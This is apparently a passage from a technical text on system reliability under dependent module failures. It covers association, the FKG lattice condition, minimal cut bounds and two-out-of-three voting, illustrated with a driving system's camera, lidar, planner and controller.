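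Weather and light usually change a module's probability of failure without determining whether it fails. Let Z be the operating conditions, coded so that higher values are better, and let R_i(Z) be the probability that module i works under them. Suppose the modules fail independently once the conditions are fixed. Let the U_i be independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of Z, and let module i work when U_i ≤ R_i(Z). This reproduces the correct probabilities, and the state X_i is non-decreasing in Z and −U_i as long as R_i never falls when a condition improves. If the conditions are associated, then by the union property the conditions and the variables −U_i together form an associated set. The states X_i are non-decreasing functions of that set, so they are associated too.

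Patterson (1969), in *Reliability Models for Components with Correlated Failures*, credits Pollyak with a 1962 result about shared conditions, which predates the Boeing report. In Pollyak's model, components work in a random environment and fail independently once the environment is fixed. The components' reliabilities must be *equally ordered*, meaning that no change of environment makes one component more reliable and another less reliable. Averaged over environments, a chain's reliability is then at least the value calculated by assuming independence, and a redundant system's reliability is at most the value calculated that way.

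Association can hold where equal ordering does not. In the invented figures below, darkness and rain occur independently. The camera is sensitive to both, and the lidar only to rain.

| Conditions | Share of demands | Camera fails | Lidar fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and dry | 45% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Dark and dry | 45% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Bright and rainy | 5% | 0.0008 | 0.011 |
| Dark and rainy | 5% | 0.0084 | 0.011 |

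Moving from a dark, dry road to a bright, rainy one makes the camera slightly more reliable and the lidar much less reliable, so their reliabilities are not equally ordered across conditions. But neither sensor becomes less reliable when the light improves or the rain stops. Since light and rain are also independent, the sensors' states are associated. Averaged over the four conditions, the camera fails with probability 0.001 and the lidar with probability 0.002, as in the running example. They fail together with probability 0.0000056, which is 2.8 times the probability if their failures were independent.

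The argument also requires the causes themselves to be associated. If it rained mostly by day, good light and dry weather would have a negative covariance, so they would not be associated. Each sensor would still get worse in the dark and in the rain, but we could no longer use this argument to establish the sign of the dependence between the sensors.

*A general strong law of large numbers and applications to associated sequences and to extreme value theory* (2015) notes that Gaussian variables are associated when all their correlations are non-negative. Suppose each module has a safety margin and fails when the margin drops below zero. If the margins are jointly Gaussian and no two are negatively correlated, the module states are associated. Pairwise correlations are enough here because they determine all the dependence among jointly Gaussian variables, but not among the module states in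 the coin example.

### The size of the error

Association determines the direction of the error from assuming independence, but not its size. For a redundant pair in which each module fails with probability 0.001, association raises the lower limit on the pair's failure probability from 0 to 0.000001, the value under independence, but leaves the upper limit at 0.001.

Data on pairs of modules become more informative once association is established. For three modules, the error in the chain's product is d − (c_12 + c_13 + c_23), where d is the error in the product for the redundant set. Association makes the chain's error zero or negative, and d zero or positive. Together these give

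0 ≤ d ≤ c_12 + c_13 + c_23.

A similar limit holds for n modules. When one of the states X_2, …, X_n changes from 0 to 1, their sum rises by 1 and their product by at most 1. The sum minus the product is therefore non-decreasing, and its covariance with X_1 is non-negative. It follows that

Cov[X_1, X_2…X_n] ≤ Cov[X_1, X_2] + … + Cov[X_1, X_n].

Using this at each step of the earlier induction gives

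0 ≤ P(all modules work) − ∏(1 − p_i) ≤ Σ_{i<j} c_ij,

and the same limits apply to P(all modules fail) − ∏p_i. If associated modules have no correlation in any pair, they are fully independent. The coin example is possible only because its modules are not associated.

Newman's inequality extends this to associated variables of any kind. *Normal approximation for subgraph counts in age-dependent random connection models* (2025) states it in terms of the joint characteristic function, the average of e^{i(u_1X_1 + … + u_nX_n)} as a function of u_1, …, u_n, which determines the joint distribution. For associated variables, this function differs from its value under independence by at most the sum of |u_ju_k| Cov[X_j, X_k] over all pairs.

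These limits are much more useful for a chain than for a redundant set. Suppose three associated modules each fail with probability 0.001, and every pair has a covariance of 10⁻⁷, a correlation of only about 0.0001. Assuming independence gives the chain a failure probability of 0.002997, which is too high by at most 0.01%. The same assumption gives the redundant set a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, but the true value could be as high as 3.01 × 10⁻⁷, about 300 times larger.

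This difference affects a practice described in *Large deviation upper bounds for sums of positively associated indicators* (2014). Mathematical papers often approximate the probability that none of a set of associated events occurs by its value under independence. The approximation is good when the events are rare module failures with small covariances, in which case "none occurs" means that a chain works. It can be wrong by orders of magnitude when the events are modules working, since "none occurs" then means that a redundant set has failed.

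### The case for the premise

The theorem of Esary and colleagues assumes associated variables, and its proof gives no reason to believe that real modules are associated. Patterson considers it plausible that components in a common environment become less reliable as the environment becomes more severe. But Pollyak's model also requires them to fail independently once the environment is fixed. Patterson's counterexample is two transistors that are physically dependent because they are mounted on a common heat sink. Their failures may still be correlated, but the model no longer applies without modification.

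Patterson also warns against reading the theorem as design advice. A chain of associated modules is more reliable than a chain of independent modules with the same p_i. But exposing modules to a common stress to correlate their failures will usually raise the p_i as well, and the chain may become less reliable.

Brady and Singpurwalla, in *Stochastically Monotone Dependence*, find positive dependence under common conditions relatively easy to justify, but they describe how operators could make it negative through maintenance. In harsh conditions, operators may devote more maintenance to a system's most important components, which then perform better than expected while the neglected ones do worse. Two components might have independent lifetimes in normal conditions, positively dependent ones in mild conditions and negatively dependent ones in harsh conditions. Whether the dependence across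 all conditions is still positive depends on how common each condition is and how much the components' reliabilities rise and fall together between conditions.

An engineer with many modules cannot confirm association by working through the definition, because every pair of non-decreasing functions with values 0 and 1 must have non-negative covariance. There are 20 such functions for three modules, 168 for four and about 5.6 × 10²² for eight. One clearly negative covariance is enough to refute association. When the joint distribution is known or modelled, the engineer can instead check the FKG lattice condition, which implies association and which *Positive association of the oriented percolation cluster in randomly oriented graphs* (2017) describes as sometimes very easy to check.

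## The FKG inequality and how to check its condition

By the FKG inequality, module states are associated if their joint probabilities satisfy a certain condition, which an engineer who has those probabilities can check by arithmetic. The inequality extends an older one that covers only independent modules.

### Harris's inequality

Harris (1960), in *A lower bound for the critical probability in a certain percolation process*, studied an infinite square grid in which each link is active with probability p, independently of all the others. One of his lemmas concerns *increasing* events, which activating more links can bring about but never undo. For any two increasing events A and B,

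P(A ∩ B) ≥ P(A)P(B).

With modules in place of links, an increasing event is the event that some coherent system works. Suppose three independent modules each work with probability 0.9, and modules 1 and 2 form one chain while modules 2 and 3 form another. Each chain works with probability 0.81, so treating the chains as independent gives a probability of 0.656 that both work. The true probability is 0.729, because both chains work exactly when all three modules do. The chains are dependent because they share module 2, and by Harris's lemma such sharing never makes the dependence negative.

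The lemma came six years before the Boeing report, which proved the same result for general non-decreasing functions by showing that independent variables are associated. In *A short proof of the Harris-Kesten Theorem*, Bollobás and Riordan (2008) remark that the lemma is very simple to prove once somebody has thought of the statement, and that Kleitman later rediscovered it in combinatorics. The lemma's drawback for reliability work is that it assumes the modules fail independently, which is the assumption in doubt.

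### The lattice condition

In *Correlation Inequalities on Some Partially Ordered Sets*, Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre (1971) replaced independence with a weaker condition. They were working on models of magnets and thought Harris's inequality had received too little attention.

Let x and y be two states of the whole set of modules. In their coordinatewise minimum x ∧ y, a module works only if it works in both x and y. In their maximum x ∨ y, it works if it works in at least one of them. The FKG lattice condition is

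P(x ∧ y) P(x ∨ y) ≥ P(x) P(y) for all x and y.

The theorem of Fortuin and colleagues is that module states whose joint distribution satisfies this condition are associated.

For a camera and a lidar, let x be the state in which only the camera has failed and y the state in which only the lidar has. Then both sensors have failed in x ∧ y and neither has in x ∨ y, so the condition reads

P(both fail) P(neither fails) ≥ P(only the camera fails) P(only the lidar fails).

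The left side minus the right side equals c, the covariance of the two failures. This is the only comparison to check for two modules, because the two sides of the condition are identical whenever one state is at least as good as the other in every module. The lattice condition, association and c ≥ 0 are therefore equivalent for two modules, but not for three or more. The condition is the same whether 1 stands for a working module or a failed one, since recoding swaps the minimum and the maximum.

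### A proof by induction

A single variable is always associated. Suppose the theorem holds for n − 1 modules, and suppose for now that every state of the n modules has positive probability. For two non-decreasing functions F and G, split the covariance according to the state of module n:

Cov[F, G] = E{Cov[F, G | X_n]} + Cov{E[F | X_n], E[G | X_n]}.

When X_n is fixed, the distribution of the other modules still satisfies the lattice condition, so the first term is non-negative by the theorem for n − 1 modules.

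The second term is non-negative if neither average falls when module n goes from failed to working. Independence guaranteed this when the Boeing report joined two associated sets. Here the lattice condition has to do it. Let P_1 be the distribution of the other modules when module n works, P_0 their distribution when it fails, and r(z) = P_1(z)/P_0(z). If z′ is at least as good a state as z, applying the lattice condition to (z, module n works) and (z′, module n fails) gives r(z′) ≥ r(z). So r is non-decreasing. Write F_1 and F_0 for the function F with module n working and failed, and E_1 and E_0 for averages under P_1 and P_0. Then

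E_1[F_1] ≥ E_1[F_0] = E_0[rF_0] ≥ E_0[r] E_0[F_0] = E_0[F_0].

The first inequality holds because F is non-decreasing. The second holds because r and F_0 are both non-decreasing functions of n − 1 modules that are associated under P_0. The last step uses E_0[r] = 1. The average of F is therefore at least as high when module n works as when it fails, and the same is true of G, which completes the induction.

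Fortuin and colleagues take a similar approach for a wider class of ordered sets. They also show that the theorem still holds when some states have probability zero. If x and y both have positive probability, the lattice condition forces x ∧ y and x ∨ y to have positive probability too, so we can apply the argument to the possible states alone.

### The four functions theorem

Ahlswede and Daykin found a more general result in 1978. Let a, b, c and d be non-negative functions of the module states such that

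a(x) b(y) ≤ c(x ∨ y) d(x ∧ y) for all x and y.

Then, summing each function over all states,

Σa × Σb ≤ Σc × Σd.

Chan and Pak (2026), in *Equality conditions for correlation inequalities*, call the FKG inequality an easy consequence of the Ahlswede–Daykin four functions theorem. We can assume F and G are non-negative, because adding a constant does not change a covariance, and let a = FP, b = GP, c = FGP and d = P. The theorem's hypothesis holds because F(x) ≤ F(x ∨ y), G(y) ≤ G(x ∨ y) and P satisfies the lattice condition. The theorem then gives E[F] E[G] ≤ E[FG].

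The theorem also shows that an engineer may leave a module out of the analysis. If x and y are states of the remaining modules and z is the state of the omitted one, the theorem applies to P(x, z), P(y, z), P(x ∨ y, z) and P(x ∧ y, z) as functions of z. Summing over z gives the lattice condition for the remaining modules.

Chan and Pak determined when the FKG inequality is an equality, a question that had been open for about half a century. For modules whose states all have positive probability, their result means that F and G have zero covariance only if the modules divide into two groups, independent of each other, with F depending on one group and G on the other. Under the lattice condition, a chain's independence product is therefore exact only if all its modules are independent. Otherwise it is too high, and the product for a redundant set is too low.

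### Checking two modules at a time

Ten modules have 1,024 states and more than half a million pairs of states. If every state has positive probability, it is enough to compare states that differ in exactly two modules. Hold all the other modules in some fixed combination of states, and let i and j be the two that vary. The comparison is then

[P(both fail) P(neither fails)] / [P(only i fails) P(only j fails)] ≥ 1,

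where each probability includes the fixed states of the others. The left side is the *odds ratio* of the two failures. It is the factor by which the odds of module i failing rise when module j goes from working to failed. The lattice condition requires this factor to be at least 1 for every pair, whatever the other modules are doing.

To see why pairs are enough, start from the state x ∧ y and repair modules one at a time until the state is x. Each repair multiplies the probability of the current state by some ratio. By the pairwise comparisons, that ratio can only be the same or larger when more of the other modules are working. Now make the same repairs starting from y, which ends at x ∨ y. At each step at least as many modules are working as before, so

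P(x ∨ y)/P(y) ≥ P(x)/P(x ∧ y),

and this is the lattice condition.

Checking the FKG condition for n binary variables takes n(n − 1)/2 × 2^(n−2) pairwise comparisons (Fallat, Lauritzen and colleagues, 2015, *Total positivity in Markov structures*). That is 6 comparisons for three modules and 1,792 for eight, far fewer than checking association directly would need.

The repair argument divides by probabilities, so it can break down when some are zero. Suppose that only module 1 fails on half of all demands, and only modules 2 and 3 fail on the other half. The two possible states differ in all three modules, so every pairwise comparison is 0 ≥ 0 and the check passes. Yet modules 1 and 2 each fail half the time and never fail together. Fallat and colleagues give a weaker requirement that still makes the check valid, which is that whenever x and y are possible, so is every state between x ∧ y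 and x ∨ y.

They also apply the check to counts of three symptoms of a pregnancy disorder in 4,649 women. Their table gives two odds ratios for each pair of symptoms, one with the third symptom absent and one with it present. The six ratios range from about 1.8 to 5.1, all above 1, so the observed frequencies satisfy the lattice condition. Reliable modules are harder to check from counts, because three of the six odds ratios involve the rare state in which all three modules have failed, so an engineer will more often run the check on a model of the failures.

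### Failures that reinforce each other in pairs

In one such model the condition can be read off the parameters. Let y_i be 1 if module i fails and 0 if it works, and suppose

log P = constant + Σθ_i y_i + Σ_{i<j} θ_ij y_i y_j.

The θ_i set how often the modules fail, and θ_ij is the interaction between failures i and j. Every other term cancels in the odds ratio of i and j, leaving e^{θ_ij} whatever the other modules do. The lattice condition therefore holds exactly when no θ_ij is negative. In the magnets of Fortuin and colleagues, the θ_ij describe how strongly neighbouring atoms favour the same alignment, and the θ_i describe an external magnetic field. The strength of the field does not affect whether the condition holds, and neither does the reliability of the modules.

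For a numerical case, take three modules, give each failure a weight of 0.001, and let each pair of failures multiply the weight by 5:

| Modules that fail | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.996994 |
| One given module only | 0.001 | 0.000997 |
| Two given modules only | 0.001² × 5 = 0.000005 | 0.00000498 |
| All three | 0.001³ × 5³ = 0.000000125 | 0.000000125 |

The weights of all eight states add up to 1.003015, and dividing each weight by this total gives the state's probability. All six odds ratios equal 5, so the modules are associated. Each module fails with probability 0.001007. If the modules were independent, the redundant set would fail with probability 1.02 × 10⁻⁹, but its actual failure probability is about 122 times as high. The chain fails with probability 0.003006, slightly less than the 0.003018 calculated by assuming independence.

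The model can also include a three-way term that multiplies the weight of the triple failure by a factor m. The odds ratio of two failures is then 5 if the third module works and 5m if it has failed. The lattice condition holds if m is at least 0.2, so it can still hold when a triple failure is somewhat rarer than the pairwise terms alone would imply.

Shared operating conditions can also produce the lattice condition. In Pollyak's model, modules fail independently within each environment, and equal ordering means that the environments can be ranked from worst to best. For each module, the probability of each state given the environment satisfies the lattice inequality in the module's state and the environment's rank. Products of such functions also satisfy the inequality, and summing over the environments preserves it, by the same argument as for leaving out a module. Pollyak's assumptions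 therefore imply the lattice condition as well as association. Fallat and colleagues note similar results for statistical models with a single hidden factor.

### How the conditions rank

The lattice condition implies association, association implies positive orthant dependence, and positive orthant dependence implies a non-negative covariance for every pair. With three or more modules, none of these implications can be reversed, and one family of distributions contains counterexamples to all three converses.

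Suppose three modules all fail together with probability t, and each fails alone with probability 0.1 − t. Exactly two never fail. Each module then fails with probability 0.1 for any t between 0 and 0.1, and none fails with probability 0.7 + 2t. The four conditions start to hold at different values of t:

| Condition | Smallest t | Deciding comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative pairwise covariance | 0.01 | Two given modules fail: t against 0.1² |
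| Positive orthant dependence | 0.0145 | All three work: 0.7 + 2t against 0.9³ |
| Association | 0.0182 | F_1 occurs with "F_2 or F_3": t against 0.1 × (0.2 − t) |
| FKG lattice condition | 0.1 | Modules 1 and 2 fail while module 3 works: 0 × (0.7 + 2t) against (0.1 − t)² |

At t = 0.012, every pair of modules fails together with probability greater than 0.01, the value under independence. But all three modules work with probability 0.724, which is below the 0.729 expected under independence, so assuming independence is anti-conservative for the chain.

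At t = 0.015, the orthant inequalities hold. All three modules fail with probability 0.015, compared with 0.001 under independence, and all three work with probability 0.730, compared with 0.729. Each pair is also more likely to fail together, and to work together, than under independence. But the modules are not associated. The event "F_2 or F_3" has probability 0.185, so if it were independent of F_1, the two would occur together with probability 0.0185. They occur together with probability only 0.015, because module 1 fails together with another module only when all three fail.

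At t = 0.019, the same test compares 0.019 with 0.0181 and passes. Passing one test does not prove association, but for three modules there is a complete list of tests. Fortuin and colleagues stated it in 1971, and *Conditional Association and Spin Systems* (Liggett, 2005) gives a proof. Three modules are associated exactly when nine covariances are non-negative: those between each pair of failures, between each failure and the event that both other modules fail, and between each failure and the event that at least one of the others fails. By symmetry, the nine covariances take only three distinct values here. At t = 0.019 these are 0.009, 0.0171 and 0.0009, so the modules are associated.

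They do not satisfy the lattice condition. Let x be the state in which only module 1 fails and y the state in which only module 2 fails. Each has probability 0.081, so P(x)P(y) is 0.0066, but P(x ∧ y) is 0 because x ∧ y has exactly two failures, which never occurs. The zero probabilities are convenient but not necessary. Liggett separates the two conditions with a distribution of the same shape in which exactly two failures are very rare but possible.

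The lattice condition is strict. When Fallat and colleagues drew 100,000 joint distributions of three binary variables uniformly at random, 2,195 satisfied it, and with four variables none did. The failure distributions of real modules are not drawn at random, however, and a known structure changes the odds considerably. For example, a quarter of the three-variable distributions in which two variables are independent given the third satisfy the condition.

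A failed check still leaves other routes to association. Fortuin and colleagues give one that requires very little data. Let q be the probability that some but not all of the modules fail. The modules are associated if

q² ≤ 2 P(all work) P(all fail),

whatever the probabilities of the individual mixed states. If some but not all modules fail on 0.3% of demands and all of them fail on five in a million, the left side is 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ and the right side is 9.97 × 10⁻⁶, which is just enough. The test works because the all-working and all-failed states are comparable with every other state, and so contribute only positively to any covariance. It is far from necessary. The family at t = 0.019 is associated but fails it.

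### Fixing the state of a module

At t = 0.019, modules 1 and 2 in the family have a positive covariance, because they fail together with probability 0.019 and independence would give 0.01. On the 90% of demands where module 3 works, their covariance is negative, because each fails with probability 0.081/0.9 = 0.09 but they never fail together, whereas independence would give 0.0081. On the remaining 10%, each fails with probability 0.19, and they always fail together. Assuming independence for a redundant pair made of modules 1 and 2 is therefore anti-conservative overall but conservative when module 3 works.

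This reversal cannot happen under the lattice condition. If module 3 works in both x and y, it also works in x ∧ y and x ∨ y, so every comparison among states with module 3 working is already part of the original condition. Conditioning divides all four probabilities by P(module 3 works), which leaves the inequality unchanged. The same holds if module 3 has failed, or if several modules have known states, so the remaining modules still satisfy the lattice condition and are associated. Liggett also notes the converse, that the lattice condition holds if the modules stay associated after fixing the states of any subset of them. An engineer who has established the lattice condition can therefore keep the same conclusions about the direction of the error when a car continues in a degraded mode with one sensor known to have failed.

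Other kinds of selection can still reverse the sign. *Non-interactive correlation distillation, inhomogeneous Markov chains, and the reverse Bonami-Beckner inequality* points out that the conditioning event must contain x ∧ y and x ∨ y whenever it contains x and y. "At least one sensor fails" does not qualify, because it includes the states in which only the camera or only the lidar has failed but excludes their maximum, the state in which both work. Suppose a camera and a lidar fail independently with probabilities 0.001 and 0.002, and the car logs only demands on which at least one of them fails. The camera fails on 33% of the logged demands and the lidar on 67%, so if their failures were independent within the log, both would fail on 22% of logged demands. Both actually fail on only 0.07%. An engineer using only that log would find a strong negative dependence between two sensors that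 fail independently.

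## Systems that mix chains, redundancy and voting

The small driving system is a chain with a redundant pair inside it, so assuming independence introduces two errors in opposite directions. Suppose the camera and the lidar fail together on one demand in 100,000 and all other failures are independent. The system then fails with probability 0.00012, and the engineer's estimate of 0.000112 is too low. If, in addition, the controller fails only on demands where the planner also fails, the true probability drops to 0.00011 and the same estimate is too high. The modules are associated in both cases. Huseby and Dahl conclude that for an arbitrary structure we cannot say for certain what effect wrongly assuming independence will have. But we can find out which multiplications are safe by breaking the system into its cuts.

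### Minimal cuts and minimal paths

A *cut* is a set of modules whose joint failure brings the system down, whatever the other modules do. It is *minimal* if no smaller set within it is also a cut. A *path* is a set of modules that keeps the system working as long as all of them work, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it is also a path. The driving system's minimal cuts are {camera, lidar}, {planner} and {controller}, and its minimal paths are {camera, planner, controller} and {lidar, planner, controller}.

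A coherent system fails exactly when all the modules in at least one minimal cut fail. If all the modules in a cut fail, the system fails by the definition of a cut. Conversely, if the system has failed, the set of failed modules is a cut, because further failures cannot repair a coherent system. If we remove modules from this set one at a time, for as long as the remainder is still a cut, we end with a minimal cut whose modules have all failed.

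Every coherent system therefore behaves like a chain whose links are its minimal cuts, and each link is a redundant set. If K_1, …, K_k are the minimal cuts, then

φ(x) = min over j of (max of x_i for i in K_j).

Huseby and Dahl give the same formula for lifetimes. The system lasts as long as its shortest-lived minimal cut, and a cut lasts as long as its longest-lived module.

The links in this chain can share modules, so an engineer could not always build it. Suppose a car has two sensors and two computers. Sensor 1 feeds computer 1, sensor 2 feeds computer 2, and a data connection lets either sensor feed the other computer. Reliability texts call this layout a bridge. No arrangement of chains and redundant sets can reproduce it using each module only once. Its minimal cuts are {sensor 1, sensor 2}, {computer 1, computer 2}, {sensor 1, connection, computer 2} and {sensor 2, connection, computer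 1}, so every module belongs to two of them.

### The minimal cut bound

Let q_j be the true probability that all the modules in minimal cut K_j fail on the same demand. Let κ_j be 1 if at least one of them works and 0 if they all fail. Each κ_j is a non-decreasing function of the module states, so if the modules are associated, the κ_j are associated too. The system works when every κ_j is 1, and the inequality for chains of associated modules gives

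P(system works) = P(κ_1 = … = κ_k = 1) ≥ ∏(1 − q_j).

This is the minimal cut bound. Multiplying across cuts is conservative if each q_j is the true joint failure probability or an upper limit on it. Multiplying within a cut, which replaces q_j with the product of the p_i, is anti-conservative unless the modules in the cut are independent. If an engineer does both, the estimated failure probability may be too high or too low.

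The bound is very accurate when modules fail independently. If every module in the bridge fails with probability 0.01, the system fails with probability 0.00020195 and the bound gives 0.00020199. If the two sensors fail together on one demand in a thousand, the system fails with probability at least 0.001, which is about five times the probability calculated under independence.

Esary and colleagues proved the bound for a harder case, in which failed components are repaired and returned to service and the system must work throughout a mission. In their numerical example, the system needs two of its three independent components. When the mission is as long as a component's mean time to failure and the mean repair time is a hundredth of that, the reliability is 0.9449 and the bound is 0.9439. They warn that the approximation is poor when a single shock can destroy several components at once,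 because such a shock breaks several cuts and the bound counts each one separately.

The bound can overstate the failure probability by at most a factor of k, the number of minimal cuts. The true failure probability is at least the largest q_j, and the bound gives at most Σq_j, which cannot exceed k times the largest q_j.

The sum Σq_j is also an upper limit on the system's failure probability, even without association, for the same reason that the p_i of a chain can be added. When the q_j are small, the sum and the product limit are almost the same. Association then improves the limit only slightly, and the limit depends almost entirely on the q_j.

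Dependence within cuts can also change how much one design improves on another. *Reliability Block Diagram* gives the standard result that duplicating each module is at least as effective as duplicating the whole system. Take a chain of two modules that each fail with probability 0.001. Duplicating the modules leaves two minimal cuts, each consisting of a module and its copy. Duplicating the whole chain adds two more, each consisting of the first module from one chain and the second module from the other. If all failures are independent, the two designs fail with probabilities of about 0.000002 and 0.000004. If each module and its copy fail together with probability 0.00001, these probabilities rise to about 0.00002 and 0.000022. The advantage of duplicating modules shrinks from a factor of two to about 10%, because both designs contain the cuts in which identical modules fail together.

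### Bounds without joint failure data

An engineer who knows only the p_i, and can argue that the modules are associated, still has limits on both sides:

max over minimal paths of ∏(1 − p_i) ≤ P(system works) ≤ min over minimal cuts of (1 − ∏p_i).

Each product runs over the modules in one path or one cut. The left-hand side holds because the system works whenever all the modules in a path work, and under association the probability of that is at least the product of their reliabilities. The right-hand side holds because the system fails whenever all the modules in a cut fail, and under association the probability of that is at least the product of their failure probabilities.

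*Stochastic Bounds for Generalized Systems in Reliability Theory* (Shinmori, Ohi and Nishida, 1990) extends both kinds of bound to components with partly degraded states, even when some of these states cannot be ranked against each other. In one of its examples, two independent components each have a perfect state, a failed state and two intermediate states, neither of which is better than the other. The probability that the system is in its best state is 0.480, and the bounds built from generalized cuts and paths are 0.466 and 0.606.

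### The running example solved

The best path through the driving system is the camera, the planner and the controller. It works with probability at least

0.999 × 0.9999 × 0.99999 = 0.99889,

so the system fails with probability at most 0.00111. The planner alone is a minimal cut, so the system fails with probability at least 0.0001.

| What the engineer can justify | System failure probability |
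|---|---|
| All four modules fail independently | 0.000112 |
| The modules are associated | Between 0.0001 and 0.00111 |
| The two sensors fail together with probability at most 0.00005 | At most 0.00016 |

The upper limit of 0.00111 is the failure probability the system would have without the lidar, if the other three modules were independent. Adding the lidar therefore doesn't lower the limit the engineer can prove from association alone. The same premises can't give a lower limit, because the modules are associated and the system fails with exactly this probability if the lidar fails whenever the camera does, while the planner and the controller fail independently of the sensors and of each other. Adding failure probabilities, as was done earlier without assuming association, gives the same limit to within one part in 10,000.

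A separately justified limit on joint sensor failures changes the result far more. The figure of 0.00005 is 25 times the independence product for the sensors, and an engineer could support it with about 60,000 test demands on which the sensors never failed together. Adding the three cuts gives

0.00005 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00016,

which is 43% above the estimate under full independence. The calculation assumes nothing about how sensor failures relate to planner or controller failures. Even proving that the sensors never fail together would only lower the limit to 0.00011, because the planner would still fail on one demand in 10,000. Testing the sensor pair down to 0.000002, which takes 1.5 million demands, would therefore be a poor use of effort in this system.

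### Two-out-of-three voting

A designer can install three sensors and act on the majority instead of accepting a report from either of two. A *two-out-of-three* system works if at least two of its three modules work. We assume that the voter never fails, and we count any demand on which two modules fail as a system failure, even if their wrong outputs differ. Each pair of modules is then both a minimal cut and a minimal path. The system is a chain of three overlapping redundant pairs, so assuming independence combines the error it causes in a chain with the error it causes in a redundant pair.

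Torrado (2026), in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*, gives the exact formula, which in terms of module failures is

P(voting fails) = P(F_1 ∩ F_2) + P(F_1 ∩ F_3) + P(F_2 ∩ F_3) − 2P(F_1 ∩ F_2 ∩ F_3).

The subtraction is needed because the three pairs count each triple failure three times. If the modules are independent and each fails with probability p, the formula becomes 3p² − 2p³.

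Suppose the three modules always fail on the same demands, as three copies of one program might when given the same input. Voting then fails with the same probability p as each module. For p = 0.01, assuming independence gives 0.000298, which is about 34 times too low. For p = 0.6, it gives 0.648, which is conservative. The modules are associated in both cases, but the error changes sign at p = 1/2.

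To see why, let only modules 1 and 2 depend on each other, with covariance c, and let module 3 be independent of both. Compared with independence, dependence adds c to the probability that modules 1 and 2 both fail and c to the probability that both work. It takes 2c away from the probability that exactly one of them fails. Voting always fails when both have failed and never when both work. When exactly one has failed, module 3 decides, and voting fails with probability p_3. The net change is

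c − 2cp_3 = c(1 − 2p_3).

The independence product is therefore anti-conservative as long as the deciding module is right more often than not. Condorcet's jury theorem has the same threshold. *A note on the probability of at least k successes* explains that if an odd number of experts vote independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority is right more often than any single expert.

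Real modules fail on far fewer than half of demands, so one might hope that the independence product is always anti-conservative for them. Association does not guarantee this. Take the three associated modules from the previous section that each fail with probability 0.1, all together with probability 0.019 and otherwise one at a time:

| Layout | Independence product | True failure probability |
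|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.271 | 0.262 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| Redundant set | 0.001 | 0.019 |

The product for voting is conservative here because voting tolerates failures that occur one at a time. The exception remains even when the modules are more reliable. Suppose each module fails with probability 0.001, all three fail together on 2.5 demands in a million, and exactly two never fail together. The modules are still associated, but voting fails with probability 0.0000025, which is less than the product of 0.000003.

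Both columns of the table add up to 0.3. On a demand with one failed module only the chain fails, with two failed modules voting fails too, and with three all the layouts fail. The number of layouts that fail is thus always the number of failed modules, whose mean is p_1 + p_2 + p_3 regardless of dependence. Torrado proves the general version, that for identically distributed lifetimes the effects of dependence on the n systems needing 1, 2, …, n of the modules cancel in total. For three modules, in the notation used earlier, the chain's error is d − Σc_ij and the redundant set's is d, so the voting system's must be

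Σc_ij − 2d.

Under association, d lies between 0 and Σc_ij, so this last error can be positive or negative. The voting product is conservative when d is more than half of Σc_ij.

However, for associated modules, assuming independence can underestimate a voting system's failure probability by far more than it can overestimate it. If each module fails with probability p, any given pair fails together with probability at least p², so the voting system also fails with probability at least p². The independence calculation gives less than 3p², so it is always less than three times too high. But it can be too low by orders of magnitude. Suppose each module fails with probability 0.001, all three fail together on one demand in a million, and all other failures involve exactly two modules, with each pair equally likely. These modules are associated, because the nine covariances that decide association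 for three modules are all positive. The voting system fails with probability 0.0015, which is about 500 times the result of the independence calculation and 1.5 times the failure probability of a single module.

No dependence can make it worse than that, because every voting failure requires at least two module failures, so the failure probability is at most (p_1 + p_2 + p_3)/2. This is tighter than the limit from the best path, which is about 0.002 in the same example. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the general limit for weighted majority votes among classifiers. With correlated errors, the vote can be wrong more often than its average member, but never more than twice as often.

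The direction of the error is also predictable in more ordinary models. In the earlier model where each pair of failures multiplies the weight by five, voting fails with probability 0.0000151, about five times the estimate that assumes independence. An engineer who wants a guarantee should not rely on that estimate. The sum of the three measured pair probabilities is an upper limit on the probability that voting fails, whatever the dependence between modules. If the engineer also has a measured lower limit on the probability that all three modules fail, subtracting twice that value from the sum gives a tighter upper limit.

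### Exact calculations with a dependence model

Recent work on dependent modules mostly describes the dependence with a copula. *Predicting failure times of coherent systems* (2024) writes system reliability as a linear combination of the reliabilities of chains. For the driving system, this means

P(system works) = P(camera path works) + P(lidar path works) − P(all four modules work).

A copula gives the three probabilities on the right for any module reliabilities. *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components* (2024) uses the same representation to measure how much each component matters. These formulas determine the sign, but they require the joint distribution, which module tests do not provide.

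Torrado separates the two ingredients of the error. For a system that needs k of n modules with identically distributed lifetimes, the true reliability is

independent reliability + Σ ρ_m w_m.

Each coefficient ρ_m describes one component of the dependence, such as a particular interaction among four modules. The weight w_m depends only on k, n and the modules' common failure probability, so an engineer can calculate it without knowing the dependence. In the main example, two sets of five modules have the same dependence within every pair, but one set has an additional four-way dependence. For a given strength of this interaction, the systems that need two or four of the five modules change the most, with a maximum weight of 0.042, compared with 0.022 for majority voting and 0.019 for the chain and the fully redundant system.

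These maxima are absolute changes in reliability, and they occur where modules fail between a third and two thirds of the time. Suppose a system needs four of its five modules to work, and each module fails with probability 0.01. If modules fail independently, the system fails with probability 0.00098, and the four-way term changes this by at most about 0.0000001.

This is not evidence that higher-order dependence is harmless among reliable modules. Torrado's example uses the Farlie–Gumbel–Morgenstern family, in which a pair's joint failure probability is at most twice its value under independence. The general decomposition also requires the copula to have a density whose square has a finite integral. For two modules, this implies that the share of one module's failures that coincide with the other's tends to zero as failures become rarer. Two computers with a common power supply violate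 the requirement if a supply failure stops both at the same instant, and such shared causes are the main threat to redundant designs.

Some comparisons between designs need no dependence model. Torrado's earlier paper *Comparing the reliability of coherent systems with heterogeneous, dependent and distribution-free components* ranks systems under conditions on their structures, copulas and lifetime distributions. One example compares two-out-of-three voting with a chain of module 1 and a redundant pair, modules 2 and 3. In that example, the modules are independent and their lifetime distributions differ between the two systems. If both designs use the same three modules, voting is at least as reliable as the chain under any dependence, because the chain works only when module 1 and at least one other module work, and voting then works too.

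## When positive dependence can be argued for perception, planning and control

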